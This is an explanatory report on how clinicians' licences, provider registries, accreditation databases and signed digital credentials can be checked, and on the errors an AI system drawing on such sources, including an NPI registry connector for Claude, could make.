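Many organisations hire a credentials verification organisation (CVO) to collect the evidence for them. The Joint Commission tells hospitals to evaluate such an agency at the start and then periodically, using ten principles. The principles were written for people who buy reports, but they also apply quite well to a data source behind an AI system.

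| What the agency should do | Would it apply to an AI system's data source? |
|---|---|
| 1. Tell users what information it can provide | Yes, when a developer chooses the source |
| 2. Document how it collects and verifies information | Yes, when a developer chooses the source |
| 3. Explain its gaps, response times and quality controls | Yes; the gaps determine what an empty result means |
| 4. Agree on a format with the user | Yes, but a published query format would do |
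| 5. Make clear what comes from a primary source | Yes, in every record |
| 6. Date information that can go out of date | Yes, in every record |
| 7. Certify that it passes on accurately what it obtained | Yes, and the model's answer needs a similar check |
| 8. Show whether it has sent all its primary source information on an item, or where to find more | Yes, in every record |
| 9. Let users take concerns to its quality control staff | Yes, so that people can get errors corrected |
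| 10. Arrange to communicate changes | Yes, if the system stores copies; less so if it looks up each fact afresh |

Principles 5, 6 and 8 matter most while the model is writing. Suppose the source returns "Dr A, Ohio, active". The entry has no date, so it could be from this morning or from before the licence lapsed. It also doesn't show whether it came from the Ohio board or from Dr A's own profile, or whether the source left out a disciplinary order it holds.

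Principle 3 governs what the model may conclude when a search finds no record. If a database covers only physicians, a search for a nurse will find nothing, even if the nurse's licence is valid.

The seventh principle covers a record's path from issuer to user, but an AI system needs it to cover one more step, because a language model restates the record in its own words. Even if an agency certified its data perfectly, the model could still write an old status from memory, like the system that wrote "Bulgarians" after receiving Slovakia's entry.

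An agency can also claim to meet a principle by interpreting it loosely. FSMB, which runs the verification service FCVS, published its answers to all ten principles in *FCVS meets The Joint Commission's (TJC) ten principles*. On the tenth, FSMB answered that no communication of changes is necessary because the credentials are static once verified. That's reasonable for a medical degree, but FCVS also reports board certification and sanctions, which do change. FSMB dates its sanctions report, so a careful user would know to check again.

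NCQA certifies agencies itself, separately for each of 11 services such as verifying licences or work history. According to NCQA (2025), an accredited insurer that uses a certified agency does not have to evaluate it beforehand, audit its files each year or read its semiannual reports. This avoids much duplicated work, but one agency's mistake could reach many insurers before any of them checks for it.

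NCQA says that its standards do not specifically address AI but that it may consider an organisation's use of AI when deciding on accreditation. In June 2026 it gathered leaders from more than 50 healthcare organisations. According to NCQA (2026), they agreed that automated credentialing checks need authoritative sources, clear provenance and timestamps, which is close to principles 5 and 6. They also wanted people to keep handling the exceptions.

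### How old a verification may be

A verification shows a credential's status on a single day, and NCQA limits how many days may pass between that day and the credentialing decision. It shortened most of these limits for files processed from July 2025, explaining that the old ones dated from when organisations gathered credentials by hand (NCQA, 2024).

Accredited organisations make the credentialing decision themselves, while certified agencies pass their findings to a client. The agencies have tighter time limits, presumably to leave the client time to decide.

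| Item | Old limit (accreditation) | 2025 limit (accreditation) | 2025 limit (certification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 180 days | 120 or 180 days (sources differ) | 90 days |
| Board certification | 180 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| Malpractice history | 180 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| State licensing sanctions | 180 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| Medicare and Medicaid sanctions | 180 days | 120 days | 90 days |
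| Work history | 365 days | 180 days | 120 days |
| Application attestation | 365 days | 180 days | 120 days |

Education has no limit in days, because a degree doesn't lapse. The organisation just has to verify it before the decision.

Sources disagree on the time limit for verifying a licence. NCQA's September 2025 e-book gives 180 days for accreditation. But UnitedHealthcare, which changed its credentialing plan to meet the new NCQA requirements, gives 120 days for primary source verifications and 180 for the attestation. Partnership HealthPlan of California, which cites the 2025 NCQA standards, also uses 120 days.

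The correct accreditation limit for the licence is very probably 120 days, not 180. Every other item in the e-book with a 180-day limit for accreditation has a 120-day limit for certification, and every item with a 120-day limit for accreditation has a 90-day limit for certification. Only the licence pairs 180 with 90. If 180 were correct, the licence would also be the only item whose accreditation limit had not been shortened, although licences are among the credentials most likely to change. The one limit that NCQA's list of corrections raises from 120 to 180 days is for work history. Most likely, the e-book kept the old licence limit by mistake. An organisation that keeps to 120 days satisfies either version.

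These limits applied to surveys that began between July 2025 and June 2026, according to NCQA's *Credentialing Accreditation & Certification Programs*. NCQA's March 2026 corrections to the next edition do not mention time limits, which is only weak evidence that the new edition kept them.

The age of a verification is easy to confuse with the credential's expiry date. Suppose Dr A's Ohio licence expires on 10 June 2026 and an insurer verifies it on 1 April.

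- If the committee meets on 20 May, the verification is 49 days old and the licence is still current. The committee can rely on it.
- If the committee meets on 20 June, the verification is only 80 days old but the licence has expired. The insurer must check again.
- If Dr A renews in time and the committee meets on 10 August, the April verification is 131 days old. It is too old under a 120-day limit but would pass under a 180-day one.

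A verification can also become wrong before it expires. If the board suspends Dr A on 2 April, the insurer may still hold an earlier verification that is well within the time limit. The monthly monitoring is meant to catch such changes, but it covers only clinicians who have already joined the network. An AI system that stores register entries has the same problem, and a 120-day limit would be far too long for a patient deciding whom to see tomorrow. The system would do better to give the date of the check than to call the licence "verified".

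### Real licences from sold diplomas

Primary source verification can fail when the issuer is dishonest, as it did in the case of the Florida nursing schools investigated in the federal Operation Nightingale.

In January 2023 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 25 people over a scheme to sell nursing diplomas and transcripts. It counted more than 7,600 fake diplomas from three schools, which had all closed by then: Siena College, Palm Beach School of Nursing and Sacred Heart International Institute. The documents let buyers sit the national nursing examination without completing the required training, and those who passed could apply for a state licence. In press reports, officials' figures for how many passed ranged from about 2,400 to about 2,800, roughly a third of the buyers.

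Several defendants later pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted others. Some state nursing boards annulled licences obtained with these diplomas, and others asked the nurses to surrender them. Some nurses contested this, saying they had attended the schools.

The fraud could pass nearly every check a hospital makes. Suppose Nurse C bought a diploma, passed the examination, obtained a licence and applied for a job in 2021. The hospital asks the state board, which confirms the licence because it is real. If the hospital also asks the school, the school confirms the diploma, because the people selling diplomas can also answer enquiries about them. Nurse C is not on the sanctions lists, since nobody has caught Nurse C yet. The hospital could record the date, the checker and the result of every step as the Joint Commission requires.

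Asking the school named on a diploma to confirm it will expose a forgery, but not if the school puts false graduates in its own records. Checking the school against a list of accredited institutions would expose an unrecognised diploma mill, but it helps much less if a recognised school also sells diplomas.

The examination stopped most of the buyers because the schools did not control it. But a written examination can't show that someone has completed supervised hours with patients.

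A chatbot with access to the state board's register in 2021 could have correctly said that Nurse C held a current licence, but it would have repeated the hospital's mistake if it inferred from this that Nurse C had completed a nursing programme. The register establishes who holds a licence, but it is weaker evidence that the holder met the requirements for one. After the board annulled the licence, a new lookup would show the change, but a copy of the register from 2021 would still show the old status.

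### Time, cost and false claims caught

Estimates of how long credentialing takes range from a few weeks to a few months. UnitedHealthcare's *Medical Provider* page gives up to 45 days or more after a complete application is received, depending on how quickly medical schools, residency programmes, specialty boards and hospitals reply. FSMB says its verification service aims for an average of 29 days or less for a first application and 15 for later ones, but these targets date from around 2017 and cover only the gathering of evidence.

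California gives a health plan 90 days to decide on a clinician's credentialing application. If the plan misses the deadline, the applicant generally receives provisional approval for 120 days, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1374.198*. Legislators probably added this rule because plans did not always finish quickly.

Most of the delay probably comes from waiting for replies and committee meetings, since looking up one licence on a board's website takes minutes. A chatbot would therefore probably not need weeks to check a licence, but these figures suggest that some facts, such as a residency from decades ago, may be impossible to confirm quickly online.

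There is much less evidence on cost. The accreditors and insurers describe a lot of labour but do not give a price per file. Leaders at NCQA's June 2026 meeting complained of significant duplication and manual effort. This is plausible, as a clinician who joins five networks may go through much the same checks five times. But many of those present represented companies with an interest in cheaper credentialing, including several that sell the technology for it.

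There is even less evidence on how much false information the system catches. NCQA's surveys measure whether an organisation did the checks properly and on time, not how much false information the checks caught. In its draft, NCQA reviews a random sample of up to 40 initial files and 40 recredentialing files, and gives its top rating for an item if at least 90% of the files comply. If 5% of all initial files had a faulty verification, a sample of 40 would include none of them about 13% of the time.

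Staff who verify credentials can also falsify the records, so a recorded verification date does not prove that the check was done that day. NCQA requires organisations to report fraud or misconduct that affects 5% or more of their files, and gives falsified verification dates as its example.

Measuring the catch rate would require submitting applications with false entries and counting how many got through, or rechecking a large sample of approved files against independent evidence. Neither NCQA nor the Joint Commission reports such a test in its published rules and guidance. Operation Nightingale gives a count of false diplomas but not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other applicants with false diplomas the boards and employers turned away. There is good reason to think that asking the issuer catches forged certificates and lapsed licences, but there is no good estimate of how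 many false claims it misses.

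## Registers of health professionals: contents, errors and software access

The National Provider Identifier (NPI) registry is a free federal database that covers all the states and the whole range of health professions. Software can query it, which makes it more attractive than querying every state board separately for a developer who wants an AI system to check clinicians. The government created the registry so that insurers and clinicians could identify each other in claims and payments. It can help an AI system find a clinician, but the system can't use it to determine whether that clinician holds a valid licence.

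### Who gets a number and what the record holds

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) called for a standard identifier for health care providers, and a federal rule made the ten-digit National Provider Identifier (NPI) that standard in 2004. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programmes, assigns the numbers. According to CMS's *NPI Fact Sheet* (2024), any health care provider may obtain one. A doctor or nurse practitioner can have only one NPI, while a hospital or group practice can have several. An incorporated doctor can hold one personally and another for the corporation.

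The NPI is a reliable identifier because CMS never reassigns it to another provider and it stays the same when a provider's name or address changes, according to Brown University's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System (NPPES)*. But providers supply most of the other information in NPPES, the database behind the public registry, and CMS does not independently verify most of it.

| Field | Who supplies it | What it can support |
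|---|---|---|
| NPI | CMS | A provider with this number exists or once existed |
| Status of the NPI | CMS | The number is active or deactivated |
| Name, addresses, telephone | The provider | A starting point for finding the person |
| Specialty code | The provider | The specialty that the provider reported |
| Licence number and state | The provider | Which state board to ask |
| Date of last update | The system | How old the entry may be |

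Suppose Dr A added an Ohio licence number to their NPI record in June 2024. After the licence lapses in June 2026, the record will still show the number next to an active NPI. A provider covered by HIPAA must report changes within 30 days, but the record has no field for a licence's status or expiry date, so Dr A could do little to report the lapse except delete the number.

Less conscientious providers have little reason to update their information. According to the Tuva Project's *Provider Data*, nobody regularly asks them for updates, and there is no explicit penalty for leaving information out of date. When a provider updates PECOS, the system for enrolling in Medicare, the change can pass automatically into NPPES. Changes in NPPES don't pass into PECOS, so a doctor who corrects an address in NPPES may still have the old one in PECOS.

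CMS deactivates NPIs for reasons that include death, the closure of an organisation and fraud. It then publishes only the number and the deactivation date, so looking up a deactivated NPI does not show whose it was.

### How software queries the registry

Software can search the registry through its public query interface, using an NPI to get one record or a name, place or specialty to get a list. CMS updates the registry daily, according to its *Data Dissemination*, and publishes a full file every month and a file of changes every week. The full file has 330 columns, according to Brown University's *Data Dictionary*. CMS keeps no old copies, so a developer who may later need to show what a record contained on a given day must save a copy.

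The search rules can easily mislead a model that doesn't know them. rOpenSci, which publishes research software, documents them for its own search function:

- A search can use the start of a name followed by an asterisk, but only after at least two letters.
- An option for similar first names makes a search for Robert also return Rob and Bob. It doesn't work together with the asterisk.
- A state alone is not enough; the search needs another criterion, such as a surname or a specialty.
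- Unless the software specifies otherwise, a search by place matches mailing addresses as well as practice addresses. A doctor "in Boston" may only receive letters there.

The interface returns at most 200 records per request. *Searching the NPPES* explains that software can skip ahead to get more, but only up to 1,200 records over six requests. The registry doesn't report the total number of matches, according to the documentation of cyanheads' *npi-providers-mcp-server*, a connector from an independent developer. A user who gets exactly 1,200 records therefore can't tell from the results how many more matched, if any.

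rOpenSci's function fetches only 10 records by default. A model using a tool with that setting could search for a common name, fail to find Dr A among the first 10 results and wrongly conclude that Dr A is not in the registry.

### The check digit

The last digit of an NPI depends on the other nine, which lets software catch typing errors. The calculation is the Luhn algorithm, which banks also use for card numbers. CMS (2024) works through it for the number 1234567893 in a specification for checking Medicaid data:

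1. Double the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth digits. This turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 into 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18.
2. Add up the digits of those results: 2 + 6 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 = 23.
3. Add the digits that were not doubled: 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. The running total is 43.
4. Add 24, which makes 67.
5. Subtract the total from the next multiple of ten: 70 − 67 = 3. The last digit of the number is 3, so it passes.

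The 24 comes from the digits 80840. Cook explains in *National Provider Identifier (NPI) and its checksum* that the algorithm applies to the NPI with this prefix in front. Doubling alternate digits of the prefix and then adding all five gives 8 + 0 + 8 + 8 + 0 = 24 for every NPI.

The check catches any single wrong digit and nearly all swaps of neighbouring digits, so it is useful when a clerk copies a real number. It is much weaker against fabrication. For any first nine digits, exactly one final digit passes, so a random ten-digit string passes one time in ten. A model could also use the algorithm to calculate the right final digit for a made-up number.

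A number can also pass the check without belonging to anybody. Every current NPI starts with 1, and 100 million numbers starting with 1 would pass. Cook puts the number of NPIs at about 8.4 million. If these are spread evenly, a fabricated number that starts with 1 and passes the check has about an 8% chance of belonging to a real provider, though almost certainly not the intended one.

### A registry connector for Claude

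In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced a set of healthcare tools that included a connector to the NPI registry. It offered the connector for provider verification and credentialing, among other uses. Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude* describes three tools:

- `npi_validate` checks the format and the check digit, without contacting the registry.
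- `npi_lookup` retrieves the full record for an NPI, including specialty codes, addresses and state licence numbers.
- `npi_search` finds providers by name, organisation, location or specialty.

The tutorial also suggests prompts, one of which gives an NPI and asks Claude to look up the provider and "tell me if they're actively licensed". The registry cannot show whether a provider is licensed. CMS says that having an NPI does not "Ensure a provider is licensed or credentialed". Anthropic's tutorial describes the data as self-reported, but it also recommends the connector to compliance officers for verifying licensing status.

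The most likely mistake is to confuse the status of an NPI with the status of a licence. If Claude looked up Dr A in July 2026, it would receive an active NPI and an Ohio licence number, and could easily combine them into "Dr A is actively licensed in Ohio". A careful answer would be that the NPI is active, Dr A has reported an Ohio licence with that number, and only the Ohio board can confirm the licence's status.

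In another suggested prompt, the user asks whether NPI 1234567893 is valid and what type of provider it belongs to. The number is CMS's worked example, so it will pass `npi_validate`. If Claude stopped there, it could call the number valid without running `npi_lookup`, the only tool that can show whether CMS ever assigned it to anyone.

A third prompt asks for orthopaedic surgeons in California with their practice addresses. California probably has more than 1,200 of them, so the answer would be incomplete, and without a total, Claude could not tell how many were missing. The connector is still useful because it replaces an NPI written from memory with one from the registry and supplies the state and licence number needed for a proper check.

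### The National Provider Directory

CMS is building a larger source, the National Provider Directory, to address problems it acknowledges in a description of the project's software (CMS, 2025). The data in NPPES and PECOS are often inaccurate, and at least five CMS systems hold information on providers. Because of the errors in NPPES, other organisations have made and corrected their own copies more than 5,000 times, without sharing the corrections. Each provider has to update about 20 systems a month, a task CMS calls futile.

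*Waste, Fraud, Abuse... and Chaos* (Trotter, 2025) gives examples from inside the project: an anaesthesiologist recorded as a student, the Mayo Clinic listed in Georgia, and a doctor still listed after going to prison for Medicare fraud.

CMS's 2022 *Request for Information; National Directory of Healthcare Providers & Services* proposed a hub of data that the agency would verify against primary sources. That would have come close to what a credentialing office needs. CMS published the first files in April 2026, and they provide much less than that. The agency released them to get private companies' help in checking the data, according to Inside Health Policy's *Democrats Scrutinize CMS' Unintentional Leak Of Provider Social Security Numbers* (2026). Anyone can download the files in bulk from CMS's *National Provider Directory* page.

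AINPI's *NPD Provenance & Variance Insights*, an independent audit, examined 27.2 million records from the directory's April release. It traced names and telephone numbers to NPPES, addresses and specialties for Medicare-enrolled providers to PECOS, and many of the links between clinicians and organisations to vendors of electronic health record software. AINPI estimates that about 90% of the data in clinician and organisation records comes from NPPES, so most of the old NPPES errors remain. The directory does not use CAQH, an industry database whose users must reconfirm their details every 120 days.

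The audit found several problems that would affect an answer about Dr A:

- The directory marked 96.7% of clinicians as active, and this flag almost never changes. AINPI puts the share who actually practise at 85% to 90%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that range.
- Most licence entries had no start or end date, so a lapsed licence looked the same as a current one.
- Every clinician's record carried the same update date, 9 April 2026, which was the date of the release.

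The last problem is particularly awkward for an AI system. A developer who sensibly gives a date with every fact would tell users that Dr A's details were current on 9 April, even if Dr A had not updated them since June 2024.

### Social Security numbers in the licence field

In late April, Diamond and Ence Morse (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the public files contained providers' Social Security numbers, which are valuable to identity thieves. They found at least dozens in a sample of rows. CMS said the numbers were exposed because providers or their representatives had entered information in the wrong places.

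CMS removed the files and later uploaded a new batch, but this did not fully solve the problem. A scan reported in AINPI's *Social Security Numbers exposed in the NDH bulk export* found 46 exposed numbers in the April release and 41 in the 8 May release, all 41 in the field for a state licence number. The scan searched only for numbers written with dashes, because nine digits without dashes could be many other things, so these counts are minimums.

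Forty-one clinicians are a tiny share of 7.4 million, but their Social Security numbers appear in the licence field. A chatbot that accurately reported that field would disclose a Social Security number and call it a licence number. Retrieval grounding does not prevent this, because the model would be reporting exactly what the record contained. A filter that removes anything in the Social Security format before the record reaches the model would have caught all 41.

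Accounts differ on which project exposed the numbers. The Post reported that the database powers a new Medicare portal where patients can see which doctors accept which plans. Inside Health Policy reported that the numbers were in the National Provider Directory files and that a CMS adviser said the portal's directory was a separate project. AINPI's scan supports the second account because it found the numbers in the National Provider Directory files. On 20 May, Merkley and Wyden (2026), two Democratic senators, were still asking CMS how many providers the exposure affected and whether the agency had notified them.

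CMS's draft *Technical Implementation Guide for Supplying Medicare Advantage (MA) Provider Directory Data* (2025) sets out how private Medicare plans will supply their directories, first for the portal and later for the national directory. CMS planned to collect the data every day and check that the format was right and that the plan had updated its directory in the past 30 days. It would not check whether the information was true, so a wrong telephone number could pass the daily check indefinitely. The plan remains responsible for accuracy, and a senior executive must attest to it once a year.

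In February 2026, CMS was planning a "beta launch" of the national directory for later in the year (Becker's, *CMS plans beta launch of federal provider directory*). In October, it proposed a rule to make Medicare Advantage plans' directories more accurate, but most of the changes would not take effect until 2028 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes rule to clean up MA provider directories*).

### How often directories are wrong

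The best measurement of the federal databases' accuracy is from 2013, when the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reported on a survey that asked a random sample of individual Medicare providers whether their records were accurate. The review also compared each provider's entries in NPPES and PECOS and found inconsistencies for 97% of records. Addresses accounted for most of the errors. Some of the figures may have improved since, but CMS's own 2025 description of the data suggests that the problem persists.

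Insurers' directories have been tested more recently, mostly by "secret shoppers" who call the listed clinicians and try to book appointments. LaPointe (2026), in *Ghost networks haunt mental health access, study finds*, describes how Ohio State University researchers called psychiatrists and psychologists listed by the largest commercial insurers in five states. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Few Psychiatrists Listed as Accepting Medicaid Have Appointments Available* covers a similar test in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Phoenix. ProPublica reports that staff at Arizona's insurance regulator tested listings by calling mental health providers shown as accepting new patients.

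| Test | Listings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | NPPES records of Medicare providers | 48% inaccurate |
| HHS OIG | PECOS records of Medicare providers | 58% inaccurate |
| Ohio State | More than 5,800 calls, five states | About 60% unanswered; directory errors in over half of the calls that reached someone; under 25% led to an appointment |
| Medicaid plans | Clinicians who prescribe psychiatric drugs, four cities | 18% were reachable, accepted Medicaid and offered an appointment |
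| Arizona regulator | 580 providers, five insurers | 37% of calls led to no appointment |

The percentages measure different things. A call can fail because the clinician is fully booked, even if the listing is accurate. An unanswered call doesn't show whether the listing is wrong. In the Ohio State study, about 40% of calls reached somebody and over half of those revealed a directory error, so at least a fifth of all calls did. The true error rate could be far higher, depending on how many of the unanswered numbers were wrong.

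All three telephone surveys also concerned mental health, where shortages are severe, so they may overstate the problem for cardiologists. Still, no test in the table suggests that a chatbot could safely give a telephone number or insurance network from these directories without a warning. *Characterizing physician directory data quality* notes that such errors can also leave patients with surprise bills when they visit a doctor outside their network.

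None of these tests measured how often a listed clinician lacked a valid licence. The 48% inaccuracy rate for NPPES came mainly from addresses and does not mean that half its licence numbers are wrong.

### Registers that record licence status

To check a licence, the system has to consult the licensing body or an organisation that collects its records. In the United States, this usually means a state board, FSMB for physicians, or the National Council of State Boards of Nursing's Nursys database for nurses. The UK and Australia have national registers. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors in the UK, and the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) publishes a register covering 16 professions.

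All of them let the public look up a clinician for free on a website. Access for software varies much more.

| Register | Access for software | Charge for that access | How current |
|---|---|---|---|
| State boards | Varies: Washington State publishes an open dataset with a query interface, while some boards have only a search page | Free in Washington; varies elsewhere | Daily in Washington; varies elsewhere |
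| FSMB | Its Physician Data Center, for organisations with an account | Paid | Depends on when each state board sends its records |
| Nursys | Its e-Notify service, for institutions that enrol their nurses | Free | Depends on when each nursing board sends its records |
| GMC | A downloadable copy of the register | Paid subscription | Daily |
| Ahpra | Its Practitioner Information Exchange, for organisations that sign an agreement | Paid | Follows changes to the register |

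Prices and conditions change, so a developer needs to get the current terms from the operator. Permission can be a bigger obstacle than price. The terms of a free search page meant for people may forbid automated queries. A contract that lets a hospital monitor its own staff might not let a chatbot pass the same records on to the public.

An employer that enrols its nurses in Nursys e-Notify receives an alert when a licence expires or a board takes disciplinary action. That suits a hospital with a staff list, but it doesn't help a chatbot when a patient asks about a nurse nobody has enrolled. The patient can use Nursys's free public search, and a chatbot without permitted access could at least link to it.

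Software must also account for the meaning of each register's terms. A doctor in the UK can be registered with the GMC without holding a licence to practise, so registration alone does not show that the doctor may treat patients. Ahpra has a non-practising category of registration, and it publishes conditions that restrict what some practitioners may do. A tool that reported only "found" or "not found" for either register would clear people who are not allowed to practise.

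## Registers of institutions and digitally signed credentials

A register of doctors can't show whether University B, where Dr A claims to have trained, is a real university. Checking that takes a different register. "Real" can refer to at least four different facts, and the right register depends on which one is in question.

| Fact | Who decides it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | A company registrar, or the law or charter that founded the institution | Whether it teaches anybody |
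| Permission to operate | Usually a state or national education authority | Whether the teaching is any good |
| Accreditation | An accrediting or quality assurance agency | Whether a particular person graduated |
| Identity: whose name, website and telephone number are these? | No single body | All of the above |

### How a diploma mill passes some of the checks

A diploma mill sells degrees for little or no study. Suppose the owners of one register a company called B University, hoping people will mistake it for University B. They build a website and answer the university's phone themselves. They also set up a second company, which they call an accrediting agency, and have it accredit the first.

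Anyone who searches the company register will find an active company, and anyone who rings the number will be told that the degree is authentic. The website's claim of accreditation is true, but the accreditation is worthless. B University may have no state licence to award degrees, but that wouldn't prove fraud, because some American states exempt certain religious schools from licensing. To expose the fraud, somebody has to check the accrediting agency as well as the school, or notice that University B is a different institution at a different address.

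Real mills have used the same trick. In 2015 Declan Walsh reported in The New York Times that the Pakistani company Axact ran hundreds of websites for fictitious schools, along with sites for fictitious accreditors. According to MeriTalk, students and their families often can't tell whether a school is accredited or whether its accreditor is legitimate. A language model that draws on a mill's website may repeat its claims, in which case the error comes from a dishonest source rather than from fabrication by the model.

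A good school can also fail some of these checks. A public university founded by statute may be missing from the company register. Some schools choose not to seek accreditation but may still teach well, according to CONAHEC's *Postsecondary Educational Institutions and Programs Accredited by Accrediting Agencies*. A missing entry is therefore a reason to look further, but not enough to call a school a diploma mill.

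### Registers of permission and accreditation

Permission to operate is the harder of the two to look up in the United States, because each state keeps its own records. It is simpler in the UK, where the government publishes a list of the bodies that may award degrees. A British "university" that isn't on the list deserves suspicion.

The US Department of Education publishes a list of the accrediting agencies it recognises, which would show that B University's accreditor is not one of them. The Department's public database covers about 6,900 institutions and programmes that those agencies have accredited. Campus Technology's *Education Department Database Publishes Accreditation Warnings* (2017) reports that an entry includes a log of the school's accreditation statuses, with the agency's decision letter. The log can show the school's status in the year Dr A graduated, although the Department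 offers the data "without warranty".

A listing may cover less than a user assumes. The US Department of Education's *Database of Accredited Postsecondary Institution and Programs* (2025), a guide for the agencies that submit data, distinguishes between types of accreditation and between main campuses, branch campuses and additional locations. A university's accreditation is separate from that of its nursing programme, and a nursing board may care about the programme's accreditation.

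The database also omits schools outside the United States. Recognised agencies accredit some of these schools, but by law the US Department of Education can recognise only the agencies' work within the country. A university in Lebanon could therefore truthfully name a recognised American accreditor and still be missing from the database.

Europe's equivalent is the Database of External Quality Assurance Results (DEQAR). It belongs to EQAR, the European register of quality assurance agencies, and collects those agencies' reports and decisions. According to ETER's *Quality Assurance Indicators*, DEQAR contains more than 70,000 reports on more than 3,000 institutions. At the end of 2018 it had only 5,676 reports, but by EQAR's count they already covered institutions from 14 countries outside the European Higher Education Area.

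DEQAR presumably contains some negative decisions, because ETER, a database of European universities, leaves them out when it counts DEQAR's results. A tool that treated any DEQAR report as proof of accreditation could therefore mistake a rejection for an approval. DEQAR has also included short courses and alternative providers since 2023 and 2024, so an organisation listed there isn't necessarily a university.

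An empty result needs careful interpretation too, because DEQAR covers some countries better than others. Its query interface can list the countries that have institutions with at least one report. If a country isn't on that list, failing to find one of its universities is not evidence against that university.

### Registers of research bodies and companies

Biographies and papers often list affiliations with hospitals, laboratories and foundations that no education agency accredits. The Research Organization Registry (ROR) gives identifiers to these organisations as well as to universities. It covers more than 116,000 organisations and publishes a new release at least once a month.

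ROR defines research organisations broadly, including bodies that fund, manage or publish research as well as those that carry it out. ROR (2020) explains that a listing implies nothing about an organisation's reputation, ranking or quality of work. A chatbot that described an institute as "recognised by ROR" would make an identifier sound like an endorsement.

ROR can also lack an entry for a real affiliation. It does not accept faculties, colleges or other subunits of universities, according to EIFL (2025), although it may accept a substantially independent institute or laboratory. A search for "University B School of Medicine" might therefore find nothing, in which case the software should search for the university instead.

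National company registers, such as Companies House in the UK, establish whether a company exists. American companies register with individual states instead, and an EU portal links the member states' registers. These registers mostly record what companies file. Companies House did little to check filings until recently, and it began requiring directors to verify their identities only in November 2025. A director with a verified identity can still run a diploma mill, so registration doesn't show that the qualifications a company awards are legitimate.

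The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) works across borders. Financial regulators promoted it after the 2008 crisis to identify the parties to trades. A Swiss foundation, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), oversees the organisations that issue it. An LEI record gives the entity's legal name, address and local registration number. It also shows how far the issuer could corroborate those details, which few of the health registers do.

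An LEI's status, like an NPI's, is easy to misread. The registration becomes "lapsed" if the owner doesn't renew it every year, though the company may still be healthy. A separate field shows whether the entity itself is active. Most organisations have no LEI because they have never needed one for a financial transaction, so the lack of one is almost no evidence against a small clinic.

| Register | Identifier | Access for software |
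|---|---|---|
| US accreditation database | Its own number, plus those used for federal student aid and education statistics | Downloadable files |
| DEQAR | Its own number; often an ETER number too | Query interface |
| ROR | Nine characters, starting with 0 | Query interface; downloadable copy |
| Companies House | Eight characters | Query interface |
| LEI | 20 characters, of which the last two are check digits | Query interface; downloadable copy |

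All five are free to use. The LEI's two check digits are a stronger test than the NPI's single one, because a random string in the right format passes only about one time in 97. But a model could calculate them too.

### Renamed, merged and look-alike institutions

As ROR puts it, organisations "change their names, merge, split, shut down, and re-emerge", but older credentials still show the old names. Suppose a doctor has a 1990 diploma from Hahnemann University in Philadelphia. The school merged with the Medical College of Pennsylvania in the 1990s and changed its name more than once before becoming part of Drexel University in 2002. A search for a currently accredited Hahnemann University may find nothing, even though the degree is valid. Hahnemann University Hospital closed in 2019, so someone searching carelessly could also conclude that the medical school shut down then.

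Software can handle such cases if the register keeps the history. ROR marks closed organisations as inactive instead of deleting them, and can link them to their successors. LEI records can also name a successor. For a degree, the software should find the institution under its old name, follow any links to the present one, and then look for its accreditation in the year of the degree. Questions about the graduate should usually go to the present institution. If a school closed without a successor, a state agency or another school often holds its student records.

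Legitimate institutions can also have the same or similar names. Wheaton College in Illinois and Wheaton College in Massachusetts are both accredited, and Miami University in Ohio is separate from the University of Miami in Florida. Other resemblances are deliberate, as with Columbia State University, which sold degrees by post in the 1990s and had no connection with Columbia University.

A location and an official web domain usually distinguish institutions with similar names. American schools have needed recognised accreditation to register a .edu address since 2001. Such an address is a useful clue but not proof, because schools that already had one could keep it. Anyone checking a degree should also take the school's telephone number from an independent register, not from the diploma or the school's own site, because those may lead back to the very school whose legitimacy is in doubt.

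### How a signed credential works

A person checking a claim against a register consults whoever keeps the record, while a digitally signed credential is a record that the issuer gives the holder and that other people can check for themselves. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published version 2.0 of Verifiable Credentials, its standard for these signed records, in May 2025.

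Digital signing uses a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. The issuer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign each record. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone changes even one character of the record, the check fails.

Suppose University B issues Dr A's degree in this form and Dr A applies for a job at a hospital:

1. The university creates a record with its own identifier, an identifier for Dr A, the degree and the date from which the record is valid. It may add an expiry date and the location of a status list. It then signs the record.
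2. Dr A stores the signed record in a wallet, which is usually an app.
3. The hospital requests proof of the degree and sends a random number with the request. Dr A's wallet signs the number with Dr A's own key and returns it with the credential. This shows that the credential comes from someone who controls that key and is not a copy of an earlier reply.
4. The hospital's software obtains the university's public key and checks the signature on the credential.
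5. The software checks the dates and the status list to see whether the university has revoked the credential.
6. The software checks whether University B is on a list of issuers that the hospital trusts to award degrees.

In the method that W3C standardised alongside the credentials, the status list in step 5 is a string of at least 131,072 ones and zeros, and each credential has a position in it. A one at Dr A's position means that the university has revoked the degree. The hospital downloads the whole string, which is at least 16 kilobytes before compression, so the university doesn't learn whose credential the hospital is checking.

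W3C defines verification as checking whether a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, which covers steps 4 and 5. The definition expressly excludes the truth of the claims. In step 6, the verifier decides whom to trust.

These checks can detect alteration and later revocation, which a paper certificate from an applicant can't rule out. Accreditors would still have to decide whether to accept a signed credential as primary source verification. The software must also run the cryptographic checks itself, because a language model that only reads the text can't easily tell an invented signature from a genuine one.

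### The European wallet in late 2026

The European Union is building a public system for such credentials. Its Digital Identity Wallet is an app that will hold documents such as an identity card, a driving licence and education records. Each member state must offer at least one wallet, but people don't have to use one, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

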